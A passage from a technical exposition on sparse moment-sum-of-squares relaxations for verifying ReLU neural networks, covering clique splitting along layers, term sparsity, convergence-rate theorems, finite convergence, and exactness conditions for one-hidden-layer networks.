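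The remedy is to add edges until the graph is chordal, which means that every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord, an edge between two nodes that are not consecutive on the cycle. The resulting graph is called a chordal extension. In the example, adding the edge between a and c is enough. The maximal cliques become {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}, so both matrices contain the product ac, and the split bounds converge to −2. A graph usually has many chordal extensions. Magron and Wang note that finding one with the smallest possible largest clique is NP-complete, so software uses heuristics.

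Chordal graphs work because their maximal cliques can be ordered to satisfy the running intersection property. This means that the vertices a clique shares with earlier cliques all lie in a single earlier clique. The four edges of the cycle violate this property because the last edge, {d, a}, shares d with one earlier edge and a with another, and no earlier edge contains both.

### One moment matrix per clique

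The split relaxation of order d then has four ingredients:

- Each clique has its own pseudo-moments and its own moment matrix, built only from monomials in its variables.
- Each constraint goes to a clique that contains all its variables and contributes a localizing matrix there.
- If two cliques share variables, their pseudo-moments must be equal for every monomial in the shared variables.
- The objective is a sum of pieces, one per clique, and the relaxation optimizes the sum of their averages.

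Magron and Wang credit this construction to a 2006 paper by Hayato Waki, Sunyoung Kim, Masakazu Kojima and Masakazu Muramatsu. They credit the proof of convergence to a paper Lasserre published the same year. The proof requires the running intersection property and a separate constraint N − Σz² ≥ 0 for each clique. In a ReLU network, interval arithmetic gives a suitable N for every clique.

The core of the proof is a way to glue distributions together. Suppose one distribution covers (u, x₁), another covers (u, x₂), and both have the same marginal on u. We can draw u from this marginal, then draw x₁ and x₂ independently from their conditional distributions given u. This gives a single distribution on (u, x₁, x₂) that matches both. Under the running intersection property, the variables that a new clique shares with the earlier ones all lie in a single earlier clique. The same step can therefore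 attach the cliques one at a time, so splitting loses nothing for genuine distributions.

Magron and Wang minimize a quadratic objective in six variables, each between 4 and 6.36. The problem's graph contains the chordless cycle 2–3–6–5, and adding the edge 3–5 gives the maximal cliques {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 3, 5, 6} and {1, 4}. At order 1, the unsplit relaxation gives a lower bound of 20.755. At order 2, the unsplit and split relaxations both give 20.8608, but the unsplit one has 210 linear equations and the split one has 155. At order 3, the unsplit relaxation has 924 equations and the split one has 448.

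### Two neighbouring layers form a clique

*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* applies this construction to layered networks. Its first example has one input x₀, three hidden layers with one neuron each, and an output y. The constraints for x₂ = ReLU(W x₁ + b) involve x₁ and x₂ only, and the same holds at every layer, so the graph is a path and the cliques form a chain:

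```
graph:     x₀ ───── x₁ ───── x₂ ───── x₃ ───── y

cliques:   {x₀,x₁} ── {x₁,x₂} ── {x₂,x₃} ── {x₃,y}
shared:            x₁         x₂         x₃
```

With several neurons per layer, the constraints for one neuron of layer k involve that neuron and all of layer k − 1, so the graph has an edge between every two of these neurons. The constraints for layer k + 1 likewise connect every two neurons of layer k. Layers k − 1 and k therefore form a clique, and layers k and k + 1 form the next. The graph is already chordal, and each clique after the first shares only a single layer with all earlier ones, which lies in the clique just before it. A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ + 1 such cliques if the output counts as a layer. The number of matrices therefore grows with depth, and their size with width.

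If the output appears only in a linear objective, the last hidden layer can be split further. No later constraint involves more than one of its neurons, so each neuron forms its own clique with the previous layer. This is why the two neurons in the running example are in different cliques even though they lie in the same layer.

Extra constraints can destroy the sparsity pattern. DeepSDP's slope condition, when imposed on neurons from distant layers, adds edges between those layers. The verification paper omits the condition for this reason and because the number of neuron pairs grows quadratically with the number of neurons. A skip connection, which feeds the output of layer k − 1 directly into layer k + 1, also enlarges the cliques because it puts three layers in one constraint.

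The chain also shapes the certificates. For the network with one neuron per layer and objective y, a split certificate is a sum of pieces, one per clique, and the sum must equal γ − y. Only the first piece contains x₀, so x₀ has to cancel within that piece, which leaves a polynomial in x₁ alone. Repeating the argument along the chain shows that every split certificate proves a sequence of inequalities

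γ ≥ h₁(x₁), h₁(x₁) ≥ h₂(x₂), h₂(x₂) ≥ h₃(x₃), h₃(x₃) ≥ y,

where each inequality involves one clique and the semidefinite program chooses the polynomials hₖ. Each hₖ carries the bound from one layer to the next. In the moment problem, the coefficients of hₖ are the multipliers of the equations that force neighbouring cliques to agree.

### The two-neuron example in two pieces

For the network x₁ = ReLU(u), x₂ = ReLU(u − ½) with u in [−1, 1], the split replaces one 10 × 10 moment matrix of order 2 with two 6 × 6 matrices. The rows of the first are indexed by 1, u, x₁, u², ux₁, x₁², and those of the second by 1, u, x₂, u², ux₂, x₂². The two matrices share the moments E[u], E[u²], E[u³] and E[u⁴]. The number of different moments falls from 35 to 25 because the ten that contain both x₁ and x₂ are no longer needed.

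The goal is still to prove x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ ½. A split certificate consists of one piece in u and x₁ and one in u and x₂, so it must have the form

½ − x₁ + 2x₂ = [h(u) − x₁] + [½ + 2x₂ − h(u)].

The polynomial h has to lie between ReLU(u) and ½ + 2·ReLU(u − ½) on the whole interval. At u = ½ both limits equal ½, so h(½) = ½. The lower limit has slope 1 there, so h must have slope 1 too. The only straight line with these properties is h(u) = u, and it falls below ReLU(u) when u is negative. A quadratic works:

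h(u) = ½(u + ½)².

The first piece needs one square and the first neuron's equation:

h − x₁ = ½(u + ½ − 2x₁)² − 2·x₁(x₁ − u).

For the second piece, let w = x₂ − u + ½, so that the second neuron's constraints read x₂ ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and x₂w = 0. Then

½ + 2x₂ − h = x₂(1 − x₂)² + w(1 − w)² + (u − ½)²·[½(1 + u − (4/3)x₂)² + (4/9)x₂² + ½(1 − u²)] + τ·x₂w,

with τ = 4 − x₂ − w − (4/3)(u − ½)².

Each of the first two terms is a square times a polynomial that the neuron's inequalities make nonnegative. Expanding the bracket gives two squares and a square times 1 − u², which is nonnegative by the box constraint. The last term is zero on the network. No term has degree above 4, so the certificate belongs to order 2.

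One can check the second identity without expanding it fully. To the left of the kink, x₂ = 0 and w = ½ − u, and both sides reduce to w − ½w². To the right, w = 0 and x₂ = u − ½, and both sides reduce to x₂ − ½x₂². So the difference between the left side and the terms before τ·x₂w is zero whenever x₂ = 0 or w = 0. It is therefore divisible by x₂w, and τ is the quotient.

On the network the two pieces take these values:

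| u | h − x₁ | ½ + 2x₂ − h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | ½ |
| −½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | ½ |

Both pieces are nonnegative and equal zero at u = ½, where the objective reaches its maximum, so the split relaxation of order 2 is exact, like the unsplit one. The split certificate is less general than the unsplit one, which holds for every real u. Its second piece needs the box constraint because h exceeds ½ + 2x₂ when u is more than 2 away from ½, and the relaxation must assign that constraint to the clique {u, x₂}.

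The 4 × 4 relaxation that also solves this example has two additional constraints that contain the product x₁x₂. These constraints would put an edge between the neurons and merge the two cliques.

### What splitting can lose

At order 1, splitting a ReLU network does not weaken the bound. Each product of two variables has its own entry in the moment matrix, repeated only in its mirror image. The clique matrices fix some of the entries and leave the others free. Magron and Wang quote a theorem that, if the pattern of fixed entries is chordal, the free entries can be filled in to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite exactly when the clique matrices are positive semidefinite. The filled-in matrix is a feasible point of the Shor relaxation with the same objective value. The split bound of order 1 for the two-neuron network is therefore still ¾.

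From order 2 on, the same moment appears in several places in the full moment matrix. In the two-neuron example, the entry in row ux₁ and column x₂ and the entry in row x₁ and column ux₂ both stand for E[ux₁x₂]. The two 6 × 6 matrices determine neither entry. The theorem still gives a positive semidefinite filling, but this filling may have different numbers in the two places, and then it does not correspond to any list of pseudo-moments of the unsplit relaxation. The split bound can therefore be looser than the unsplit bound of the same order, but never tighter. Magron and Wang give a short program that computes a case where it is strictly looser.

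In a network, such a loss probably comes from pairs of neurons in the same layer. On the two-input toy network, the Shor relaxation failed because it did not enforce (x₁ − v₁)(x₂ − v₂) ≥ 0. If each neuron has its own clique, the matrices do not contain x₁x₂, and the two neurons can influence each other only through the inputs they share. Keeping the whole layer in one clique restores these products but makes the matrix larger. The bounds converge to the true maximum with either choice, though the speed of convergence may differ.

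### Sparsity among monomials

Correlative sparsity does not help if a single clique is too large, as happens with wide layers. Term sparsity exploits structure among the monomials that label the rows of the matrix. *TSSOS* (Wang, Magron and Lasserre, 2019) builds a graph whose nodes are these monomials and connects two of them if their product occurs in the problem or is the square of a monomial.

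Consider minimizing s⁴ + t⁴ − st over all real s and t. At order 2 the rows are 1, s, t, s², st and t². The monomial 1 has edges to s² and t², whose products with it are squares, and to st, which occurs in the objective. There is also an edge between s² and t², and one between s and t. No edge connects {s, t} to the other four. The 6 × 6 matrix therefore splits into a 4 × 4 block and a 2 × 2 block, and the method sets all entries of the Gram matrix outside these blocks to zero. The smaller problem still finds the exact minimum, −⅛, because

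s⁴ + t⁴ − st + ⅛ = (s² − t²)² + 2(st − ¼)²,

and both squares use only monomials from the larger block.

A single round may exclude products that a certificate needs, so the method repeats two steps. The first, support extension, adds an edge wherever a product of two monomials has become available. The second, block closure, adds all missing edges within each connected part of the graph, which makes new products available for the next round. The number of rounds, called the sparse order, is a second parameter alongside the relaxation order. At a given relaxation order, the bounds improve from round to round until they reach the bound of the full matrix, typically after two or three rounds. In the experiments of Wang, Magron and Lasserre, the first round always gave the full bound, though no theorem guarantees this.

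They also prove that the final blocks are those that follow from the problem's sign symmetries, which are the sign changes of variables that leave every polynomial unchanged. The example has one, since changing the signs of s and t together changes nothing. A ReLU network has none, because the inequality x ≥ 0 changes if x changes sign, and x ≥ v changes if an input with a nonzero weight changes sign. Block closure must therefore end with the full matrix. In the two-neuron example, this takes two rounds. In the first, the monomial 1 has an edge to every other monomial except x₁x₂, which gives blocks of size 9 and 1, and the second round merges them.

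The second step can keep more of the structure by adding only enough edges to make the graph chordal, rather than filling in each connected part, and using the maximal cliques of the chordal graph as blocks. In the example with s and t, the blocks are then {1, s², t²}, {1, st} and {s, t}, and the certificate above still fits. In the two-neuron network, the largest block of the first round has size 4. The split certificate for that network multiplies u by u², so it does not fit into these blocks, and the first round may give a looser bound.

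In *CS-TSSOS*, Wang, Magron and colleagues (2020) combine the two kinds of sparsity by splitting the variables into cliques and then applying term sparsity inside each clique. When a product of shared variables becomes available in one clique, it must also become available in the neighbouring cliques that share those variables, so that its value stays consistent across them. The method has two parameters, the relaxation order and the sparse order, and its bounds converge to the true optimum under certain conditions. They used it to solve problems from graph theory and power networks with up to about 6,000 variables. The network experiments in the verification paper also use this method, but the paper warns that term sparsity can remove so many monomials that no certificate remains.

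### Layer outputs as the states of a chain

The layered cliques exist only because the polynomial formulation keeps the hidden neurons as variables. Writing a network's output directly as a function of its inputs would remove the sparsity, because every input affects the output through every layer. *Global optimization of low-rank polynomials* (Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda, 2025) adds variables deliberately to create this kind of sparsity. It takes polynomials that are sums of a few products of one-variable polynomials and adds a new variable for each partial product. In one example with five variables and two products, every pair of variables interacts, so the original graph is a single clique of size 5. With the new variables, the largest clique has size 4. If the number of variables grows while the number of products stays the same, the cliques stay small.

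Their 2026 work extends this to any polynomial that one can compute step by step. The first state is s₁ = F₁(x₁), each later step computes a new state sᵢ = Fᵢ(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) from the previous state and one new variable, and the last state is the value of the polynomial. For a neural network, the states are the outputs of the layers. For example, the recursion sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁² + xᵢ needs only one number as its state, but after three steps it gives (x₁² + x₂)² + x₃, and further steps mix all the variables.

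Balada Gaggioli and colleagues build two hierarchies on such chains. The first, the state-lifting chordal hierarchy, treats the states as variables and applies correlative sparsity. Each clique contains two consecutive states and one new variable, so if a state consists of r numbers, a clique has 2r + 1 variables. For a ReLU network without new inputs at later layers, each clique again consists of the variables of two neighbouring layers.

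The second, the push-forward hierarchy, needs only one state per matrix. Its i-th distribution covers the previous state sᵢ₋₁ and the new variable xᵢ, which makes r + 1 variables. The next state does not appear, because Fᵢ determines it. To connect the steps, the relaxation requires for each monomial m in the state that

Eᵢ₊₁[m(sᵢ)] = Eᵢ[m(Fᵢ(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ))],

where Eᵢ denotes the pseudo-moments of step i. In words, the distribution with which step i + 1 starts must be the one that step i produces.

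If Fᵢ has degree p and m has degree e, the right side of the equation has degree up to p·e, which must not exceed twice the relaxation order. For a cubic Fᵢ, the equations at order 3 can cover monomials of degree at most 2 in the state, and matching the fourth moments of the state requires order 6.

The certificates of the push-forward hierarchy have the same form as the chain of inequalities for a layered network. For a maximization problem, the program optimizes over polynomials Vᵢ with Vₙ(sₙ) = sₙ, such that γ ≥ V₁(F₁(x₁)) and Vᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁) ≥ Vᵢ(Fᵢ(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)) at every later step. Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate terms and leaves γ ≥ sₙ. The bounds of both hierarchies converge to the true optimum. For the push-forward hierarchy, the proof again glues the distributions of consecutive steps along their shared state.

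Balada Gaggioli and colleagues compared the two on random polynomials whose steps are linear in the state, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem:

| | Chordal hierarchy | Push-forward hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Variables per matrix | 2r + 1 | r + 1 |
| State of 2 numbers, degree 4 in each xᵢ | six variables in 165 s | no result, even for two variables |
| State of 4 numbers, degree 2 in each xᵢ | two variables in 5 s, no result for three | six variables in 7 s |

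The push-forward hierarchy thus scales better with state size, and the chordal one with degree. In the last row, with five variables, the push-forward hierarchy was faster than the unsplit hierarchy but gave a weaker lower bound, −4.54 instead of −3.86. In a test with 1,000 variables and small matrices, the push-forward hierarchy took 30 seconds and the chordal one 36 minutes. They returned lower bounds of 2.045 and 2.076, but the true minimum was 2. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the minimum, so rounding errors in the solver had already spoiled both results at this length.

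Their neural-network example uses a cubic activation function instead of ReLU, with three neurons per layer and up to 20 layers. They solved it with the chordal hierarchy because of the high degree. ReLU would not fit the push-forward equations directly, because Fᵢ has to be a polynomial and ReLU is only piecewise polynomial. One could use a separate distribution for each combination of active and inactive neurons in a layer. Fᵢ is linear on each combination, so the degree does not rise, but a layer with m unstable neurons has up to 2ᵐ combinations.

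## What is proved about how fast the bounds converge

ReLU networks with a box of inputs meet the conditions for convergence, so the hierarchy's bounds approach the true maximum γ*, whether or not the relaxation is split into cliques. But Putinar's theorem does not give the order at which the bound comes within, say, 0.01 of γ*. This matters because the matrices grow so quickly with the order that only the first few relaxations can be solved in practice.

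The error at order d is the order-d bound minus γ*. A convergence rate limits how large this error can be as d grows or, equivalently, how large an order is needed to bring the error down to a given ε.

### Rates for general bounded sets

Jiawang Nie and Markus Schweighofer proved the first convergence rate for general constraints in 2007. According to *The Effective Lasserre's Perturbative Positivstellensatz* (2026), their bound on the degree needed for error ε is of order exp(ε⁻ᶜ), where c depends on the constraints. If c = 1, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 raises exp(ε⁻ᶜ) from about 22,000 to about 485 million.

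In *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*, Baldi and Mourrain (2021) replaced the exponential with a power of 1/ε. The power depends on the Łojasiewicz exponent L of the constraints, which measures how far a point can be from the allowed region if it violates the constraints by a small amount δ. This distance is at most proportional to δ^(1/L), which is δ for L = 1 and √δ for L = 2.

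Baldi and Mourrain proved that L = 1 under the constraint qualification, a standard condition in optimization that requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent at every allowed point. A constraint is active at a point if it holds there with equality.

A ReLU neuron fails this condition everywhere on its graph. The equation x(x − v) = 0 has gradient (−x, 2x − v) in the coordinates (v, x). Where the neuron is on, x = v and the gradient is x·(−1, 1), a multiple of the gradient of the active inequality x − v ≥ 0. Where it is off, x = 0 and the gradient is (0, −v), a multiple of the gradient of the active inequality x ≥ 0. At the kink, where x = v = 0, the gradient is zero.

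Only the failure at the kink affects L. Away from the kink, the equation and the inequality describe the same line, so the distance to the graph is at most proportional to the violation. Near the kink, the distance can be proportional to the square root of the violation, so L is at least 2. For example, the point v = 0, x = 0.1 satisfies both inequalities and violates the equation by only 0.01, but it is 0.07 away from the graph. For a whole network, L is exactly 2 if some allowed input puts a neuron on its kink. It is no larger because, if a point violates the constraints by δ, we can move its input into the box and recompute every neuron. Each neuron adds an error of at most a constant times √δ, and later layers multiply these errors only by fixed factors.

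*Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (2024) uses a polynomial bound in which the required degree grows like (1/ε) to the power 2.5·n·L, where n is the number of variables. For a network with 100 variables and L = 2, the power is 500. Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński (2022), in *On Łojasiewicz Inequalities and the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz*, removed n from the power. Their degree bound is

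O(n² · r · D⁶ · 𝔠⁷ · ε^−(7L+3)),

where r is the number of inequalities, D is their highest degree, 𝔠 is the constant that goes with L, and ε is the error divided by the size of the polynomial. The power of 1/ε is 10 for L = 1 and 17 for a ReLU network. With a power of 17, halving the error multiplies the degree bound by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000.

The paper also defines a version of L based on how far the objective can exceed γ* at a point that violates the constraints by δ, rather than on the point's distance to the region. It proves that this L is at most 1 whenever an exact certificate exists. The two-neuron network x₁ = ReLU(u), x₂ = ReLU(u − ½) with objective x₁ − 2x₂ has an exact certificate at order 2, so its proved power is 10 instead of 17. But the true power is 0, because an exact certificate works for every ε. The paper suggests that in a tight bound the dependence on ε should vanish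 when L = 1.

### Faster rates for boxes and balls

The general bounds are weak partly because they cover every possible set of constraints. For a polynomial objective over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, *An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube* (Laurent and Slot, 2021) proved that the error is at most of order 1/d², using certificates that may multiply constraints together. For Putinar certificates on the box, *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube* (Baldi and Slot, 2023) proved an error of order 1/d. It also gave the first lower bound for a standard description of a region with an interior, showing that some polynomials need a degree of order ε^(−1/8). *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (Gribling, de Klerk and Vera, 2026) improved the upper bound to (log d)³/d². For the unit ball and the sphere, *Convergence rates for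 sums-of-squares hierarchies with correlative sparsity* (Korda, Magron and Ríos Zertuche, 2023) lists a rate of 1/d².

These rates apply when the objective is a polynomial in the inputs and the box is the only constraint. None of them covers a ReLU network, even though its inputs lie in a box, because its output is piecewise linear in the inputs rather than polynomial, and its polynomial formulation adds hidden variables and equations. The rates do apply if the activation function is a polynomial, but the degree of the output then grows with every layer, tripling each time if the activation is cubic.

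### The best possible rates

In *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*, Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (October 2026) settled how the worst-case error depends on the order in these settings. For each setting, they prove an upper bound on the error that holds for every problem, and they give one problem whose error shrinks no faster than that bound. They used generative AI extensively, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results.

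| Setting | Best upper bound before | Worst-case error at order d | Covers ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any constraints that meet the boundedness condition | d^(−1/(2L)) | (log d)⁴/d² | yes |
| Any bounded region, certificates may multiply constraints | d^(−1/L) | (log d)²/d² | yes |
| Boundedness condition and independent gradients of active constraints | d^(−1/2) | 1/d⁴ | no |
| Box only | (log d)³/d² | 1/d⁴ | no |

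The theorem for the first row is stated for inequalities, but it also covers ReLU equations, since each can be written as two opposite inequalities. The certificates are the same because every multiplier of an equation is a difference of two sums of squares. For a ReLU network, where L = 2, the best earlier rate was d^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold took up to 10,000 times the order. At the new rate, it takes a little more than three times the order, ignoring the logarithm. Multiplying constraints together, which solved the two-neuron network with a 4 × 4 matrix, improves the worst case by only a factor of (log d)².

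In the slowest example in the first row, the task is to prove that x₃ ≥ 0 on the part of the three-dimensional unit ball where all coordinates are nonnegative. The constraints defining this region include x₁x₂x₃ + x₃⁵ ≥ 0 in place of x₃ ≥ 0. The gradient of this constraint vanishes at the origin, as the gradient of the ReLU equation does at the kink. The example is not a network, so it does not show that the bounds converge this slowly for any network.

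For problems in one variable, Henrion and Safey El Din (2026), in *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, proved that the error at order d of the hierarchy is O(1/d²), even if the constraints degenerate at the boundary. In one of their examples, the error is exactly 1/(2d(d − 1)). A two-variable problem equivalent to this example has a feasible region with a cusp, an infinitely sharp point, at the minimizer. The graph of a ReLU has an ordinary corner at its kink instead of a cusp. The one-variable theorem does not cover even a network with a single input, because the network also has hidden variables.

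### Rates for the split hierarchy

Korda and colleagues proved polynomial rates for the split hierarchy, with a power of 1/ε that depends on the size J of the largest clique, not on the total number of variables. On a box, if certificates may multiply constraints, the required degree grows at most like (1/ε) to the power (J + 3)/2. For Putinar certificates with L = 1, the power is 26/3 + 5J/3. The theorem also allows other values of L, so it covers layered ReLU networks, but with a larger power.

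Splitting gives smaller matrices but looser bounds, so Korda and colleagues compared upper bounds on the computation needed to reach accuracy ε with and without it. For Putinar certificates with L = 1, the split hierarchy has the smaller upper bound as ε tends to zero if n/2 > J(26/3 + 5J/3). In a network with ten neurons per layer, two neighbouring layers give J = 20, so n must exceed 1,680, which takes more than 168 layers. Because these are only upper bounds, the split hierarchy may need less computation in practice for much smaller networks.

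### When some finite order is exact

All these rates describe an error that shrinks but might never reach zero. Nie (2012), in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy*, gives three conditions under which some finite order is exact, provided that the boundedness condition also holds. They must hold at every best point:

- The gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent.
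- Every active inequality has a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier, so relaxing it slightly would improve the optimum.
- The objective gets worse to second order in every direction along which the active constraints stay fixed to first order.

Nie shows by counterexamples that one cannot drop any of the three conditions. He also proves that all three hold for generic coefficients, which explains why solvers often find exact values at low orders.

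ReLU problems are always among the exceptions because they fail one of Nie's tests for generic coefficients. The test requires the gradients of the equations to be linearly independent wherever all the equations hold, including at points outside the box. The gradient of the ReLU equation x(x − v) = 0 is zero where x = v = 0, and changing the weights moves the points where this happens but does not remove them.

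Nie's proof needs less than the three conditions, so it still applies to some networks. It relies on a theorem of Murray Marshall, whose condition concerns only the shape of the region and the slope of the objective near each best point. The redundant inequalities away from a kink don't affect this condition. Suppose that at every best input no neuron is on its kink and the output has a nonzero slope in every input coordinate. The network is then linear near each best input, which must be a corner of the box, and the objective falls at a positive rate along every edge leaving that corner. Marshall's condition therefore holds, so some finite order is exact.

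Many networks do not meet these conditions. The kinks cut the box into finitely many polytopes, and the output is linear on each, so it reaches its maximum at a vertex of one of them. Each vertex is either a corner of the box or a point where at least one neuron is at its kink. If the network has one hidden layer and nonnegative output weights, the output is convex and some corner is optimal. With weights of both signs, the best input can easily be at a kink, as u = ½ is for the two-neuron network. That network still has an exact certificate at order 2, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

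A kink can also rule out an exact certificate at every order. One example has two copies of the same neuron, x₁ = x₂ = ReLU(u) with u in [−1, 1], and the objective x₁ − x₂, which is always zero. An exact certificate would express x₂ − x₁ as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. The coefficient of x₁ on the left is −1. On the right, the sum of squares and the box term must vanish at u = x₁ = x₂ = 0, so they have no linear part there, and the ReLU equations have none either. The inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − u ≥ 0 can contribute only nonnegative amounts, so the coefficient on the right cannot be −1.

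The order-2 bound is still exactly zero. By the ReLU equations, E[x₁²(x₂ − u)] and E[x₁(x₂ − u)²] sum to zero. Both are diagonal entries of localizing matrices and cannot be negative, so both are zero. A zero on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix makes its whole row zero, which gives E[x₁(x₂ − u)] = 0, and by symmetry E[x₂(x₁ − u)] = 0. These two sum to −E[(x₁ − x₂)²], so E[x₁ − x₂] = 0. Order-2 certificates prove x₁ − x₂ ≤ ε for every ε > 0, but their coefficients grow without limit as ε shrinks. Nie proves that a problem of this kind cannot become exact at a finite order if the search for certificates attains its optimum. The optimum is always attained when the region has an interior, but the graph of a network has no interior.

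*On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (2024) shows that deciding in advance whether some finite order is exact is computationally hard. Checking a relaxation after solving it is much easier. *Finite convergence and minimizer extraction in moment relaxations with correlative sparsity* (Fantuzzi and Fuentes, 2025) extends the rank test for the unsplit hierarchy to the split one. Each clique's moment matrix must pass the test, as must the moment matrix of the variables that a clique shares with an earlier one. If the cliques also have the running intersection property, the bound is exact and an algorithm can extract optimal points from the matrices. Earlier versions required all these ranks to be equal, or the shared matrices to have rank 1.

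The two-neuron network passes this check at order 2, with rank 1 for both clique matrices and for the shared matrix of u. But the check can fail even if the bound is exact. The toy network x₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂), x₂ = ReLU(u₁ − u₂) with output x₁ + x₂ reaches its maximum of 2 at every point of the edge u₁ = 1. Solvers tend to return a mixture of all optimal points, and because there are infinitely many here, the rank keeps growing with the order.

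### A 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron

Nie notes that finite convergence also holds if the equations have only finitely many real solutions. The ReLU equations have infinitely many, because the inputs vary continuously, but the neurons have only finitely many on/off patterns. This suggests a formulation that is exact at a known order.

For each of the k unstable neurons, we can add a variable z with z² = z, so that z is 0 or 1, and replace the equation x(x − v) = 0 with x = z·v. The inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≥ v remain. For each of the 2ᵏ on/off patterns, let e be the product of z over the neurons that are on and 1 − z over those that are off. For example, the pattern in which the first of two neurons is on and the second is off has e = z₁(1 − z₂). At each 0/1 point, the polynomial e for the matching pattern is 1 and the others are 0. The equations z² = z imply that e² = e, and the 2ᵏ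 polynomials e sum to 1.

Once the pattern is fixed, bounding the output is a linear program. By linear programming duality, γ* − objective is then a nonnegative combination of the linear inequalities for that pattern, plus multiples of its linear equations. If no input produces the pattern, the constraints contradict each other and such a combination still exists. Multiplying each of these identities by the corresponding e² and adding them up gives a certificate for the whole network. Since e² has degree 2k and the constraints have degree at most 2, the certificate has degree at most 2k + 2. The relaxation of order k + 1 is therefore exact.

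The two-neuron network has two unstable neurons, so the argument guarantees exactness at order 3, although order 2 is already exact without the extra variables. The guarantee has little practical use for larger networks. At order k + 1, the moment matrix has a row for each of the 2ᵏ products of different z variables, so solving the 2ᵏ linear programs one by one takes less computation.

### Why no fixed order suffices for all networks

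Solving the hierarchy at an order that grows with the number of unstable neurons takes a lot of computation, but almost certainly no fixed order, such as 5, is exact for every network. Magron and Wang note that polynomial optimization is NP-hard in general, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

A construction from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. 3-SAT asks whether some true/false assignment satisfies m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables. The network has one input uᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three terms, where "not" turns uᵢ into 1 − uᵢ. One neuron computes the clause's value, min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). When all inputs are 0 or 1, this value is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is violated. Another neuron computes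 bᵢ = uᵢ − ReLU(2uᵢ − 1), the distance from uᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is the sum of all the clause values minus m times the sum of all the bᵢ, which needs only one hidden layer.

If a satisfying assignment exists, the maximum output is m. If none exists, rounding each uᵢ of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes each clause value by at most the sum of the bᵢ, so the penalty compensates for the total change across all m clauses. The rounded point violates at least one clause, so the output is at most m − 1. Any upper bound with an error below ½ therefore determines whether the clauses are satisfiable.

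At a fixed order, the size of the semidefinite program grows polynomially with the number of neurons. Under technical conditions on the size of the numbers, a computer can solve it to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. A fixed order with error below ½ for every network would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP. The same argument applies to the split hierarchy.

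### What the rates predict for orders 2 and 3

Blomenhofer and colleagues prove that, from some order onwards, the error is at most a constant times (log d)⁴/d², where d is the order. The constant and the starting order depend on the network and aren't specified, so the theorem gives no usable bound at orders 2 and 3. The constant and the starting order can't both be the same for all networks unless P = NP, because a single fixed order would then bring every error below ½. The expression (log d)⁴/d² also rises at first, from 0.06 at order 2 to 0.16 at order 3. It keeps rising until about order 7 and falls below its order-2 value only at order 80.

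The bound of Baldi and colleagues states more explicitly how it depends on the problem, but it is far too pessimistic. The two-neuron network has three variables and nine inequalities of degree at most 2, counting each equation as two inequalities. The factor n² · r · D⁶ alone is then 9 · 9 · 64 = 5,184, and the bound also includes powers of 𝔠 and 1/ε and an unspecified constant. The certificate that solves this network exactly has degree 4.

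## Networks for which a low order is proved exact

No fixed order can be exact for every ReLU network unless P equals NP, but a low order can be exact for a restricted class. Godai Azuma, Sunyoung Kim and Makoto Yamashita have published such results for networks with one hidden layer, covering order 1 in a 2025 paper and order 2 in a July 2026 paper. Several of the theorems are stated too broadly, and small examples show where they fail.

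### A single neuron at order 1

For a single neuron x = ReLU(v) with v ∈ [ℓ, h] and ℓ < 0 < h, Azuma and colleagues proved in 2025 that the Shor relaxation is exact for the objectives x and −x if the midpoint (ℓ + h)/2 is nonnegative. The relaxation uses only the three ReLU conditions and the quadratic form of the interval constraint.

The proof uses the vector picture of the relaxation, with the unit vector e for the constant 1. The interval constraint puts the vector v in a ball around c·e with radius ρ = (h − ℓ)/2. The key step is that x must lie in the same ball. For any v and x that satisfy the ReLU conditions,

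(v − x)·(c·e − x) = c(e·v − e·x) − (x·v − x·x).

The last bracket is zero by the ReLU equation. The inequality x ≥ v makes e·v − e·x at most zero, and c is not negative, so the whole expression is at most zero. The angle at x between v and the centre of the ball is therefore at least 90 degrees, so x is at least as close to the centre as v is. Hence x lies in the ball, and its component along e is at most c + ρ = h. The choice v = x = h·e attains this value. All vectors are then multiples of e, so the matrix has rank one and the bound equals the true maximum. The same argument works for the minimum.

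The idea of looking for solutions in which every vector is a multiple of e comes from R. Y. Zhang's 2020 analysis of when the first-order relaxation of a one-layer network is exact. Zhang split the relaxation into two nested problems and used the network's input as the outer variable. Azuma and colleagues used the output instead, because their problem also has a given input set and a given safety condition on the output.

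The midpoint condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the objective is x, a direct calculation shows that the relaxation is exact when h is at least a third of |ℓ|. For smaller h, the bound is too high. For v in [−5, 1], the pseudo-moments E[v] = ¼, E[v²] = 4, E[x] = 9/8 and E[vx] = E[x²] = 9/4 satisfy every constraint, so the bound is at least 9/8, while the true maximum is 1. Raghunathan and colleagues include the quadratic limit x² ≤ x on the neuron's output in their SDP, which removes the gap in this example. Azuma and colleagues leave such limits out but mention that adding them could weaken their condition.

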